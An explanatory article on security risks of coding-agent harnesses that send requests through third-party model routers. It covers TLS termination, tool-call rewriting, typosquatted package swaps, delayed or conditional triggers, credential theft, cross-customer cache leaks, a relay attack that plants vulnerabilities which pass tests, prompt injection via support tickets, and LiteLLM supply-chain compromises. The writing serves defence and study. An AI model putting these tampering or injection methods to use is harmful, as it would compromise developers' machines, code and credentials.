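# Security risks of agent harnesses that route requests among several language models

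## What are an agent harness and a model router, and whom does the user trust by using them?

A large language model takes in and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or carry a task from one exchange to the next. An agent harness is the program around the model that supplies those abilities. It assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and enforces limits on those actions. A model working through a harness is an AI agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside the code editor Cursor are harnesses for programming, the field where researchers have documented harnesses best.

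Many harnesses send their requests to an API router instead of directly to the company that runs the model. (An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed format in which one program makes requests to another.) The router accepts requests at one address and forwards them to one of several providers, the companies or servers that run models. It therefore sits between a program that can act on the user's computer and the model whose output directs that program.

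The harness affects both an agent's performance and its security. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The paper also places much of an agent's attack surface (the points where an attacker can interfere) in the harness, because that is where outside input turns into action.

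### The agent loop

Every harness of this kind runs a loop. It sends a request to the model. The model's answer may contain a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool (such as "run a shell command") and gives its arguments. If it does, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

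Anthropic illustrates this with the user prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness first sends the model this prompt, along with a system prompt (the standing instructions for the model), definitions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model responds with a call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model calls tools to read two files. In the third, it calls tools to edit one of them and rerun the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls.

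The harness, not the model, runs tool calls on the computer, so if someone alters a call before it reaches the harness, the harness runs the altered version. Tool definitions, file contents and command output accumulate in the context, the text the model works from, until the harness condenses older parts into a summary. A password in a file that the agent opened in the second turn can therefore leave the machine again with the third and fourth requests.

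Combining instructions and data in one body of text creates another weakness. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that a model has no rigorous way to separate the two, so it may follow a sentence in a web page or a bug report as if it were a command from the user. Text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection.

Tools often come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting harnesses to external tools and data. The program that provides them, called an MCP server, can be a small script on the user's machine or a large online service such as GitHub. The model reads the names and descriptions of the server's tools, so the descriptions can also contain a prompt injection. Security researchers call this kind of prompt injection tool poisoning.

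Harnesses limit the damage mainly through sandboxes and permissions, which Gertler and colleagues distinguish. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a tool can reach. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take within those limits without asking. Even in a sound sandbox, a process can delete the project it was supposed to repair, and approval rules can't contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

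Permission rules often rely on an allowlist, a list of the only commands, packages, domains or paths that the harness permits. In auto-approve mode, the harness runs tool calls without asking the user; some users call the least restricted version "YOLO mode". *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that most users of coding agents work with automatic approval, though its experiments test agents and do not measure how many users do so. Product defaults have moved toward automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier, a second automatic check, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user.

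### Two meanings of "routing"

The word "router" covers two jobs. In brokering, the router takes a request for a particular model and forwards it to a provider under one of that provider's accounts. In model selection, a component called a model selector decides which model should answer. OpenRouter, a company that sells both, treats them as independent decisions.

OpenRouter is a broker that offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through one address. LiteLLM is open-source software for running your own router, and New API is a widely copied open-source template for the same purpose. Fu and colleagues report over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's packaged image and 1.25 million of New API's. These counts include automated and repeated installations, so they are a poor measure of the number of users, but router software is plainly no longer a niche product. A router that an organisation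 runs for its own staff or software is usually called a gateway, although vendors use the two words loosely.

OpenRouter's Auto Router is a model selector that uses technology from the company NotDiamond to choose a model for each prompt. The customer can adjust its choices on a scale from 0 (most capable) to 10 (cheapest), and the default is 7. RouteLLM is an open-source library that developers can use to build a model selector into their own systems. A product can also change models without a selector. For example, an OpenRouter customer may list backup models, and the service moves down the list if the first choice is overloaded or unavailable, or if it rejects the prompt.

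A router lets people use many providers with one key instead of a separate account for each. If a provider fails, the router tries another, but this doesn't help when the router itself fails. OpenRouter acknowledges that its whole service went down for roughly 50 minutes in August 2025. Routers can also save money. For a standard request, OpenRouter weights providers without recent outages by the inverse square of their price, so one charging $1 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) is about nine times as likely to come first as one charging $3. For requests that include tools, as an agent's do, OpenRouter by default ranks providers by the quality of their tool calls before it considers price. In either case, unless users restrict the list of providers, they may be choosing only the model and not the company that reads the prompt.

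People also use routers to get access to models. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed account of a study of malicious routers, reports that routers are especially common where direct access to a provider is restricted, expensive or subject to quotas. Organisations have other reasons, and Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* lists central control of keys, usage tracking, spending limits and audit logs.

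Anthropic shows that a user can add a router to Claude Code with two settings, the router's address and a key for it. Because the change is so easy, users may make it without considering whether they trust the router. A company may also publish setup instructions for a router without having reviewed its security. Anthropic's 2025 instructions for LiteLLM said that the company did not endorse, maintain or audit the software.

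### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a developer asks a harness on a laptop to fix a failing test, and the harness reaches the model through a router. The laptop holds a gateway key issued by the router's operator. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router checks that key, chooses an account with a provider, attaches the provider's key for that account, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage. The provider sees a normal request from the router's account. The table follows the request outwards and includes an external tool, which the harness contacts separately.

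| Point on the path | What is readable there | Keys held there | What the party in control could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness on the laptop | The prompt, the files and output the agent has read, and the model's answers | Gateway key, plus any credentials the developer keeps on the machine | Any request before it leaves, and which tool calls run |
| Network between laptop and router | Addresses, message sizes and timing | None | Delivery only: it can delay or block traffic |
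| Router | The full request and the full answer, including tool calls | Provider keys, and the gateway keys that users present | The request, the choice of provider, and any part of the answer |
| Network between router and provider | Addresses, message sizes and timing | None | Delivery only |
| Provider | The full request and the full answer | Records for checking the provider key | The answer itself |
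| External tool server | The arguments of calls sent to it | Credentials for the service behind the tool | Its results and the tool's description |

The two network rows are safe because of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects data between two endpoints and lets the client check that it has reached the intended server. But the developer has named the router as that server, so the harness's valid encrypted connection ends there, and the router is said to "terminate" TLS. The router decrypts the request to process it, then sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way.

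Between the two connections, the content is plain text in the router's memory. Xie and colleagues give the example of a single coding request in which the host can read and rewrite the prompt, a command to install a software package, an API key and the model's reply. This exposure occurs when the router works as designed, without anyone breaking encryption, so *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* treats it as a structural problem that detection alone cannot solve.

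Stricter use of TLS does not help much here. A harness can insist on one particular certificate, or both sides can present certificates, but Crosley points out that such checks only confirm the router's identity and do not show that it passed on the provider's answer unchanged. The harness would need proof of that from the provider, sent with the answer, and *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no provider that enforced such a proof.

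This allows response tampering, which means changing a model's answer after the provider sends it and before the harness acts on it. Fu and colleagues stress that the command which reaches the project may no longer be the one the provider returned. Response tampering is easy to confuse with prompt injection because both can end in a malicious command on the developer's machine. But prompt injection has to influence what the model produces, while response tampering can happen even when the model has behaved perfectly, so training the model better does not defend against it.

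A request may also pass through more than one router. In an example Crosley takes from the study by Liu and colleagues, a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, who buys from an aggregator, who uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the company hosting the model. Each of these four hops has access to the plain text, but the developer has configured only the first.

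### Where the loop, the tools and the model run

People often describe an agent as "local" or "in the cloud", but those words run together three choices that matter separately for security.

The loop can run on the user's machine or on someone else's server. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes one core loop that both the command-line version of Codex and Codex Cloud use. Companies building their own agents face the same choice, and InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares a harness that Amazon's cloud division manages for its customers with one that a team builds and runs itself. Whoever runs the loop controls what goes into each request and which permission rules apply.

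A bad command can reach whatever the tools can reach. An agent process on a laptop typically inherits all of its user's access. According to Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, that often includes the network, the file system and credentials held in memory. Running the tools in a sandbox on the laptop limits this access without moving anything to the cloud. A harness on the laptop may also call a third party's MCP server, and that third party then receives whatever the agent puts into the call.

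The model usually runs on yet another machine. *Your Agent Is Not the Model* (Wright, 2026) explains that the most capable models need far more memory than most personal machines have. A command-line harness on a laptop therefore commonly depends on a remote service for every answer. However, the newsletter writer rickhigh notes that users can compile Grok Build, an open-source harness, and connect it to a model they run themselves. With a model on the same machine, there is no outside router or provider to read the traffic, but the tools keep all of their access and malicious web pages are still a threat.

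Some products are designed to allow these combinations. Codex, for example, uses one protocol between the user interface and the harness and another between the harness and the model, according to a talk published by AI Engineer. Strictly speaking, a local harness runs both its loop and its tools on the user's own machine, and a cloud-hosted harness runs both on a service operator's servers. Neither term specifies where the model runs or whether requests pass through a router. A developer who chooses a local harness to keep source code private may therefore still be sending that code to two or three companies.

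### Who might attack

The user depends on the developers of the harness and the tools, every router operator on the path, and the model provider. To some extent, the user also depends on anyone whose text the agent reads. Research on malicious routers generally assumes that the provider and the model are honest. Xie and colleagues state this assumption and exclude cases where a model issues a harmful tool call on its own. This is a reasonable way to isolate the router's part, but their guarantees do not cover a dishonest provider.

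The router operator has the strongest position of the outside parties because they already have the plain text and the provider keys, so they don't need to break encryption or manipulate a model. They can copy secrets without changing the traffic, or rewrite a tool call that will run with the developer's permissions. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers and found 9 that injected malicious code.

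An attacker who breaks into an honest operator's gateway gains much the same power over its users as a malicious operator would have. The attacker can get in through the gateway's own software. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that these versions harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

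Someone who attacks through content the agent reads needs no account and no access to the user's systems, only a place to leave text, such as a web page, a code comment or a support ticket. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a demonstration in which a public support ticket passed into a company's issue tracker. The ticket contained instructions for the agent to look for strings that begin like a common type of login token and post them in a public comment. The attack works only if the model follows the instructions, which it may not do, and if the agent has something worth stealing and a way to send it out.

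A tool author can supply hostile text, hostile code or both. According to *MalTool* (2026), an attack through the code requires that users install the tool, that the agent select it for a task, and that its code contain the malicious behaviour. The attack needs no software flaw, because the agent is using the tool as intended. Checking a tool once is not enough, because its author can change it after approval, which is known as a rug pull. Gertler and colleagues note that the changed tool keeps the trust granted to the original.

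The last attacker is another user of a shared service, who has a legitimate account on the same gateway or cloud-hosted harness and tries to gain access beyond what that account allows. Crosley, citing the project's security advisory, reports that a LiteLLM flaw published in August 2026 let any user with a valid login redirect one of the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server. The gateway would send its provider keys along with the request.

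## What can a router read and change, and how often do routers abuse it?

A router's operator can change the traffic or copy it. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of malicious routers, organized around these two options. They described two core attacks and two refinements of the first, then ran an agent through 428 routers to see which ones attacked it. Their paper remains the main evidence on how often routers attack their users.

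### Four attacks

The most direct attack, which Liu and colleagues call payload injection, rewrites a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program, and the model returns a shell command that downloads the installer from the official site. The router replaces the address with an attacker-controlled one and changes nothing else. The harness still receives a well-formed call to a familiar tool, along with the model's explanation of the installation the user wanted.

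In a subtler version, an attacker registers a lookalike package name in advance on a public index such as PyPI, and the router substitutes it for the real one. In the paper's example, which Crosley reproduces, the popular Python library "requests" becomes "reqeusts". The download still comes from PyPI, so a rule that checks only which sites the agent contacts will let it through. The bad package also stays in the machine's cache, where later sessions can pick it up.

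The other refinement is to tamper only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues list five kinds of trigger: the tool being called, words in the conversation, signs of who the user is or how the harness is set up, the time, and the number of requests so far. For instance, a router could pass on every answer unchanged until it sees a package installation in a session with no approval prompts. Testers would find nothing, and nobody would be likely to read the altered command before it ran.

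In the second core attack, secret exfiltration, the router copies secrets without altering any messages. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a database password, the router can save the password from the next request. The user sees nothing unusual because the provider's answer arrives unchanged. System prompts, tool definitions and environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system, often including keys) also pass through the router in plain text. A provider's signature on every answer would not prevent the theft, because the router receives the secret in the request, before the provider answers.

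To test whether real harnesses would accept altered calls, Liu and colleagues built a router that performs all four attacks. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four harnesses checked whether an answer matched what the provider had sent. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid format every time, and swapped package names did so 99.6% of the time. These figures only measure whether the altered calls were delivered, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still stop the command from running. Fu and colleagues therefore later studied what agents did with altered calls.

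### Why a chain hides its later hops

In a chain like the one that starts with a Taobao reseller, each router opens its own connection to the next with its own credentials. The response has no trustworthy record of the path it took. It may include a model or provider name, but any router along the way can write those fields.

An honest operator in the middle of the chain can't detect tampering any better than the user can, because an answer altered by a router closer to the provider still arrives over a valid encrypted connection and in the right format. Even when an answer is noticeably wrong, it may not be clear which intermediary caused the problem. Vetting the first operator therefore protects a user only as far as that operator vets its own suppliers.

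Chains can also undo one router's protections. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines a leak between customers that can occur even when the router's operator is honest. With prompt caching, providers store the computation for the opening of a long prompt and reuse it when another prompt opens the same way. They keep different customers' caches apart, but they identify customers by provider account, and a router commonly sends many people's requests through one account. The provider also reports how many input tokens came from the cache. If Alice sends a long confidential prompt and Bob then sends the same text through his own account at the same router, Bob can see from the cached count that somebody has used it before.

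Sun and colleagues used four requests to test whether customers shared a cache. Alice sent a new random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent something unrelated. A leak showed up as cached tokens on the second and third requests only. The third confirmed that the cache was working, and the fourth ruled out a system that reports cached tokens for everything. All five open-source gateways they ran leaked this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a provider key. On OpenRouter, they found cache reads across accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they examined. When they chained routers, an inner router that overwrote the customer's identity reopened a leak that the outer router had closed.

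The router operator can read the prompt, but Bob learns much less. He usually needs to have the text already, and he finds out only that some customer of the shared account sent it recently. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues extended a known opening piece by piece and recovered eight successive positions of a text they had planted themselves, but this required stable routing, precise token counts and many probes.

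### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who worked from the full text, describes four stages of testing. The researchers first registered an account with each router and obtained a key. They then connected a sandboxed agent to the router and gave it randomly selected tasks, some of their own and some from the benchmark TerminalBench 2.0, so that the traffic would include realistic shell commands, package installations and file operations.

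In the third stage, they executed every returned tool call while the sandbox monitored outside connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious cases and classified them as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The benign category is needed because routers convert answers between providers' formats as part of their normal work.

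The researchers used strict criteria for calling a router malicious. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. To detect theft, they used canary credentials, which are planted keys whose use reveals that someone copied them. They counted a router as stealing credentials only if someone used a key on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, after it had passed through that router.

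| Behaviour observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers with triggers are among the eight free ones that injected code. The wallet held less than $50. Some other accounts mix up these counts. Crosley, working from the abstract, first placed the 17 credential cases among the paid routers but corrected this in a later version. Fu and colleagues report 18 routers abusing credentials, apparently by adding the wallet case to the 17.

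About 2% of the routers injected code, and about 4% of the free ones led to the use of a stolen credential. Theft was therefore more common than tampering in this sample, and probably more common than the table shows, because the researchers could not detect an operator who copied a key but never used it.

No theft was found among the 28 paid routers, but this is weak evidence that paid routers steal less than free ones. If both misused credentials at the same rate, a random sample of 28 would still show no cases about 30% of the time. One of the 28 injected code, which is consistent with a true rate among paid routers of about 0.1% to 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying makes the service more stable but does not prove that tool calls arrive intact, and the data do not support a stronger conclusion.

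Although there are only two triggers, they matter because a trigger can hide an attack from testing. One router began injecting malicious tool calls only after the first 50 requests, so a cautious buyer who sent it ten test requests would get untouched answers and might conclude that it was safe. Ordinary use would soon pass that threshold. The small repair in Anthropic's example took four requests, so a developer would reach the fiftieth after about a dozen jobs of that size.

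A longer test would catch this router, but its operator could choose a higher number. The other router injected code only into sessions that appeared to be in auto-approve mode, and only when the project was written in Rust or Go, so a test with a Python project would have found nothing, however long it ran. Liu and colleagues point out that their own tests were also finite and have the same problem. Some of the 419 routers that injected nothing may inject code only under conditions that never arose.

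The counts also describe the paths requests take more than individual operators. If a router buys its access from another, the researchers see the combined behaviour of both, and the operator they paid may not be the one who stole the key. The damage to the user is the same, but we cannot tell from the table how many operators are dishonest.

The 2% comes from a sample of a commodity market, mostly Chinese-language shops and communities, so it doesn't give the chance that any particular developer's router is malicious. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the free routers in the sample. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and they did not test OpenRouter or deployments of LiteLLM. They also counted each router once, regardless of its traffic. The figures are most relevant to a developer who takes a free address from a public list,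 and much less relevant to a company that has a contract with its supplier and can sue if the supplier breaks it.

However, this market reaches beyond hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial services whose addresses appear in 187 research papers. Eleven of the 17 run on open-source redistribution software, mainly One API and its derivative New API. The services disclose little about who operates them.

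### Ordinary routers with unsafe suppliers

A router can expose its users even if its operator doesn't intend to, because the access it resells may come from an unsafe source. Liu and colleagues examined this in two "poisoning" studies, in which they acted as the supplier and observed whose traffic reached them.

In the first study, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used the key to process 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several different credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether the key had been picked up by a router operator, a reseller further along a chain, or somebody unrelated. The study does show that one leaked key can attract a large amount of traffic, some of it from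 working agents.

In the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers by putting vulnerable copies of the router program claude-relay-service on 20 domains, and copies of Sub2API and CLIProxyAPI with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this may have been routine scanning, which any exposed server attracts. But some people built the decoys into working router chains, which then carried real users' requests.

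The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and answers through those chains. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the harness was in auto-approve mode, so an inserted command could have run without anyone's approval and without an elaborate trigger. The researchers kept only aggregate data and hashes of the content.

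That 91% is a rare direct count of how people run agents, and it fits the claim by Fu and colleagues that most users work with automatic approval. But it covers only people whose requests ended up on badly secured routers, probably without their knowledge. Users who connect directly to a provider may behave differently.

The trade in cheap access helps explain why anyone would connect customers to an unknown server. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage the free access offered in chat websites and coding tools as an API. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. The projects contain 1,588 routes to 64 services, and 304 of those routes select or rotate accounts, which lets an operator spread requests over many free allowances. Of the 62 services with available terms of use, 58 explicitly prohibit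 at least one of the practices involved, so an operator who depends on such sources has a reason not to tell customers where the answers come from.

Hou and colleagues did not look for attacks on users, and many of the projects may serve only the person who installed them. But they found 210 routes on which the software turns text generated by the model into a structured tool call. On these routes, the call that the harness receives differs in form from the provider's answer even when the operator is honest, so that difference does not prove tampering.

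### Tampering that passes the tests

The sandbox used by Liu and colleagues was good at spotting commands that contact an attacker's server or install a hostile package. An attacker may prefer a less noticeable attack, such as inserting a weakness into the code that the agent writes. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, the Relay Tampering Attack, and ran it on their own router. Their results show what a router operator can do, but not how often operators do it.

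In this attack, the router first replaces a single field that the harness will act on, such as the content of a file edit, with a version that is still valid but does something different. It then sends the altered draft back to the same model to rewrite the surrounding text, keeping the altered field fixed, so that the explanation matches the edit and keeps the model's usual style. If the attacker's goal depends on information that only appears during the task, such as the location of a file, the router forwards the model's unaltered answers while they are useful and intervenes only at the turn where it has to.

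The main test used bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. For 12 of them, the researchers could construct an edit that introduced a vulnerability without obviously breaking the repair. They ran the attack with three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). The public tests, which a developer would see, checked whether the code worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was secure.

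Under attack, the code failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% without interference. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with roughly 60% without interference. Luo and colleagues summarise the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed, but both rates cover the same runs, so some of those cases must have failed the public tests too. The share of runs that passed the public tests but failed the security test must lie between about 21% and 52%. Even 21% would be serious for a developer who merges any code that passes the tests.

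The result was clearer on APPS, a collection of shorter programming problems, with 100 problems for each model. The attack lowered the pass rate on public tests only slightly, from 65.4% to 62.4%, and 99.7% of the solutions that passed contained the planted weakness. However, these programs are small and self-contained, and the Django repairs are closer to the work people give to agents.

Luo and colleagues also followed one Django repair through the real Claude Code program. The model's version kept a line that neutralises untrusted text before a web page displays it. The router changed that line to treat the text as already safe, which would let an attacker place a script in the page. Claude Code applied the change, all the tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models. A reviewer who knew Django well could have noticed the altered line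 in the code, but neither the tests nor the agent's report would have given anyone a reason to look.

The attack also works outside programming. On Agent Security Bench, which covers agents in ten professional roles, it redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases across five models. The rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of cases with the same models. Luo and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only prompt injection has to persuade the model.

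On AgentDojo, another set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 72.5% of cases, and the agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3%. With prompt injection, the agent completed the user's task in only 11.4%. An attack that leaves the user's work intact is less likely to arouse suspicion.

Disguising the edit takes an extra call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used in that turn. A user who pays the provider directly might notice the increase on the bill, but one who pays the router's operator sees only the token counts that the operator chooses to report.

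### A later look at English-language routers

Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested a different part of the market in *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026). They chose 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, had English-language websites and accepted a credit card or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price. The researchers asked for code and setup instructions, screened the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and checked anything flagged by hand. They repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. They confirmed no injections in 3,332 answers.

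This is reassuring about plain requests, but it does not contradict the earlier study. Each request stood alone, without secrets, a long history or running tools, so a router that rewrites only a working agent's tool calls had little to change. The number of requests was probably not the main limitation, since the full set of tests sent up to 185 per router and model in each round, well above a threshold of 50. The number of routers is a bigger limitation. If one router in 28 injected code, as in the paid sample of Liu and colleagues, a random group of 20 would contain no such router about half the time.

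Wu and colleagues did find that four routers returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them. One router returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a harmless dummy tool. The official APIs never did this, and no router did it in the second round. The cause may have been tampering, a faulty conversion between formats or a supplier that ignored the setting. Whatever the cause, a harness that relied on the router to enforce the restriction would have received a tool call it had forbidden.

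The researchers also put factual and reasoning questions to each router and compared the answers with those from the official API. In the first round, they flagged differences for seven of the ten cheap routers and two of the ten others, though a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). Six routers showed differences in both rounds. These routers may have quietly substituted a cheaper model, but altered instructions or settings could produce the same result.

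Token counts suggest that some routers change the request itself. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. On one question, the official count was 36, while three routers reported about 4,417, nearly all of them cached. A router adding its own long system prompt before the user's text could explain a fixed, cached block of that size, but false accounting would produce the same counts. Wu and colleagues could compare reported usage with the account balance at only one of the five routers, and there the customer was paying for the extra tokens.

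## Is a gateway that an organisation runs itself safer?

An organisation that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust an unknown reseller, such as those that Liu and colleagues found injecting code, and it can send requests straight to a provider under its own contract. But the gateway still decrypts every request and answer, and the organisation now has to keep intruders out itself.

LiteLLM is the best-documented case. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that roughly a third of cloud environments contain it, based on data from the security company Wiz. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and researchers found several ways to take over a running gateway.

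### What a gateway concentrates

A LiteLLM gateway holds an organisation's provider keys and gives each user a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. This limits the harm from a stolen laptop, because the thief gets a virtual key that an administrator can cancel without affecting other users.

However, a break-in at the gateway exposes everyone who uses it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that an intruder on the server can reach every provider key, the database password, and the master key that gives administrator access. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same server. The intruder can also read prompts, answers and logs, which in practice contain source code, customer data and passwords people have pasted in. If the organisation uses LiteLLM to connect agents to tools through MCP, the credentials for those tools are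 also on the server.

The intruder can also change answers before they reach an agent. Obsidian Security considers this the most serious consequence, because it extends the break-in from the gateway to every machine where an agent acts on those answers.

### The attack of 24 March

In March, the attackers put malicious code into the LiteLLM package and waited for users to install it, so they didn't need to break into anyone's gateway. This is known as a supply-chain attack.

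It began with a different program, Trivy, which is Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy in late February and stole an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the group released a malicious version of Trivy through all of its distribution channels.

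LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as a security check in their automated build process. They had not pinned it to one known version, so the process could pick up the malicious release. Dholakia and Jaff, who lead the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read all of these credentials, although it needed none of them. The attackers could use the stolen credentials to upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code or going through its official release process.

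LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7, which appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards and added a startup file that Python processes whenever it starts. The malicious code could therefore run on a machine where LiteLLM was installed, even if nobody had started the gateway.

The code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, tokens for Kubernetes (a system that manages servers) and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

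PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Automated builds could still have installed them in that time, because they install packages all day without waiting for a person to notice an update. Some projects that hadn't chosen LiteLLM were also exposed, because another package they used depended on it and accepted any version.

The official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was unaffected, as were customers of LiteLLM Cloud, the company's managed service. LiteLLM's developers build the image from a list of exact dependency versions, and it did not use the compromised packages. But an organisation that built its own image during those 40 minutes, without specifying a version of LiteLLM, could have included the malicious code.

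On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area over alleged membership of TeamPCP. Investigators estimate that the group's whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 credentials (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The victims included the European Commission and GitHub, but Otto links them to the malicious Trivy release, not to LiteLLM. How much of the damage came through LiteLLM is unclear, but the developer and blogger xgabriel, drawing on reporting in *Fortune*, names the recruiting company Mercor as one victim of that compromise.

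### The official pipeline publishes malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. They separated the build steps, began replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones, and started signing their Docker images so users could check where an image came from. Dholakia and Jaff hoped these changes would protect users even if someone stole the publishing credentials again.

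On 21 October, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at the company mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

An attacker used that key on 10 October. The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could propose code changes, and the company had given it a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of every repository and bypassed the extra login checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions. The attacker then ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

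A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used the owner's token to redirect the release process to malicious code, one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway.

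The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The affected Docker images were available for just over two and a half hours, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's incident report. This time the official images did not protect users, although a separate registry for enterprise customers was unaffected. The attacker also moved general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" to the malicious image, so users who had not requested version 1.107.0 could receive it.

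The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.107.0 was designed to do more than the code used in March. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the credential stealer and the backdoor both run whenever Python starts. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the stolen data included browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

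*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Some of these were probably automated, so the number of victims may be much lower. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

A valid signature shows that the official process produced a file. Checking for one would expose an image uploaded with a stolen registry password, but it can't help when an attacker controls the signing process.

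### From ordinary user to administrator

An attacker can also take over a gateway running genuine LiteLLM code. In June 2026, Obsidian Security published a chain of three flaws that let someone with an ordinary user account run any command on the server. The company rated the chain 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

LiteLLM gives each user a role. Ordinary users can call models and create virtual keys for themselves, while administrators can change the whole gateway. A virtual key can carry a list of permitted routes (the addresses of the gateway's functions), which is supposed to narrow the key's rights. For example, a user could give an agent a key that can call models but can't create further keys.

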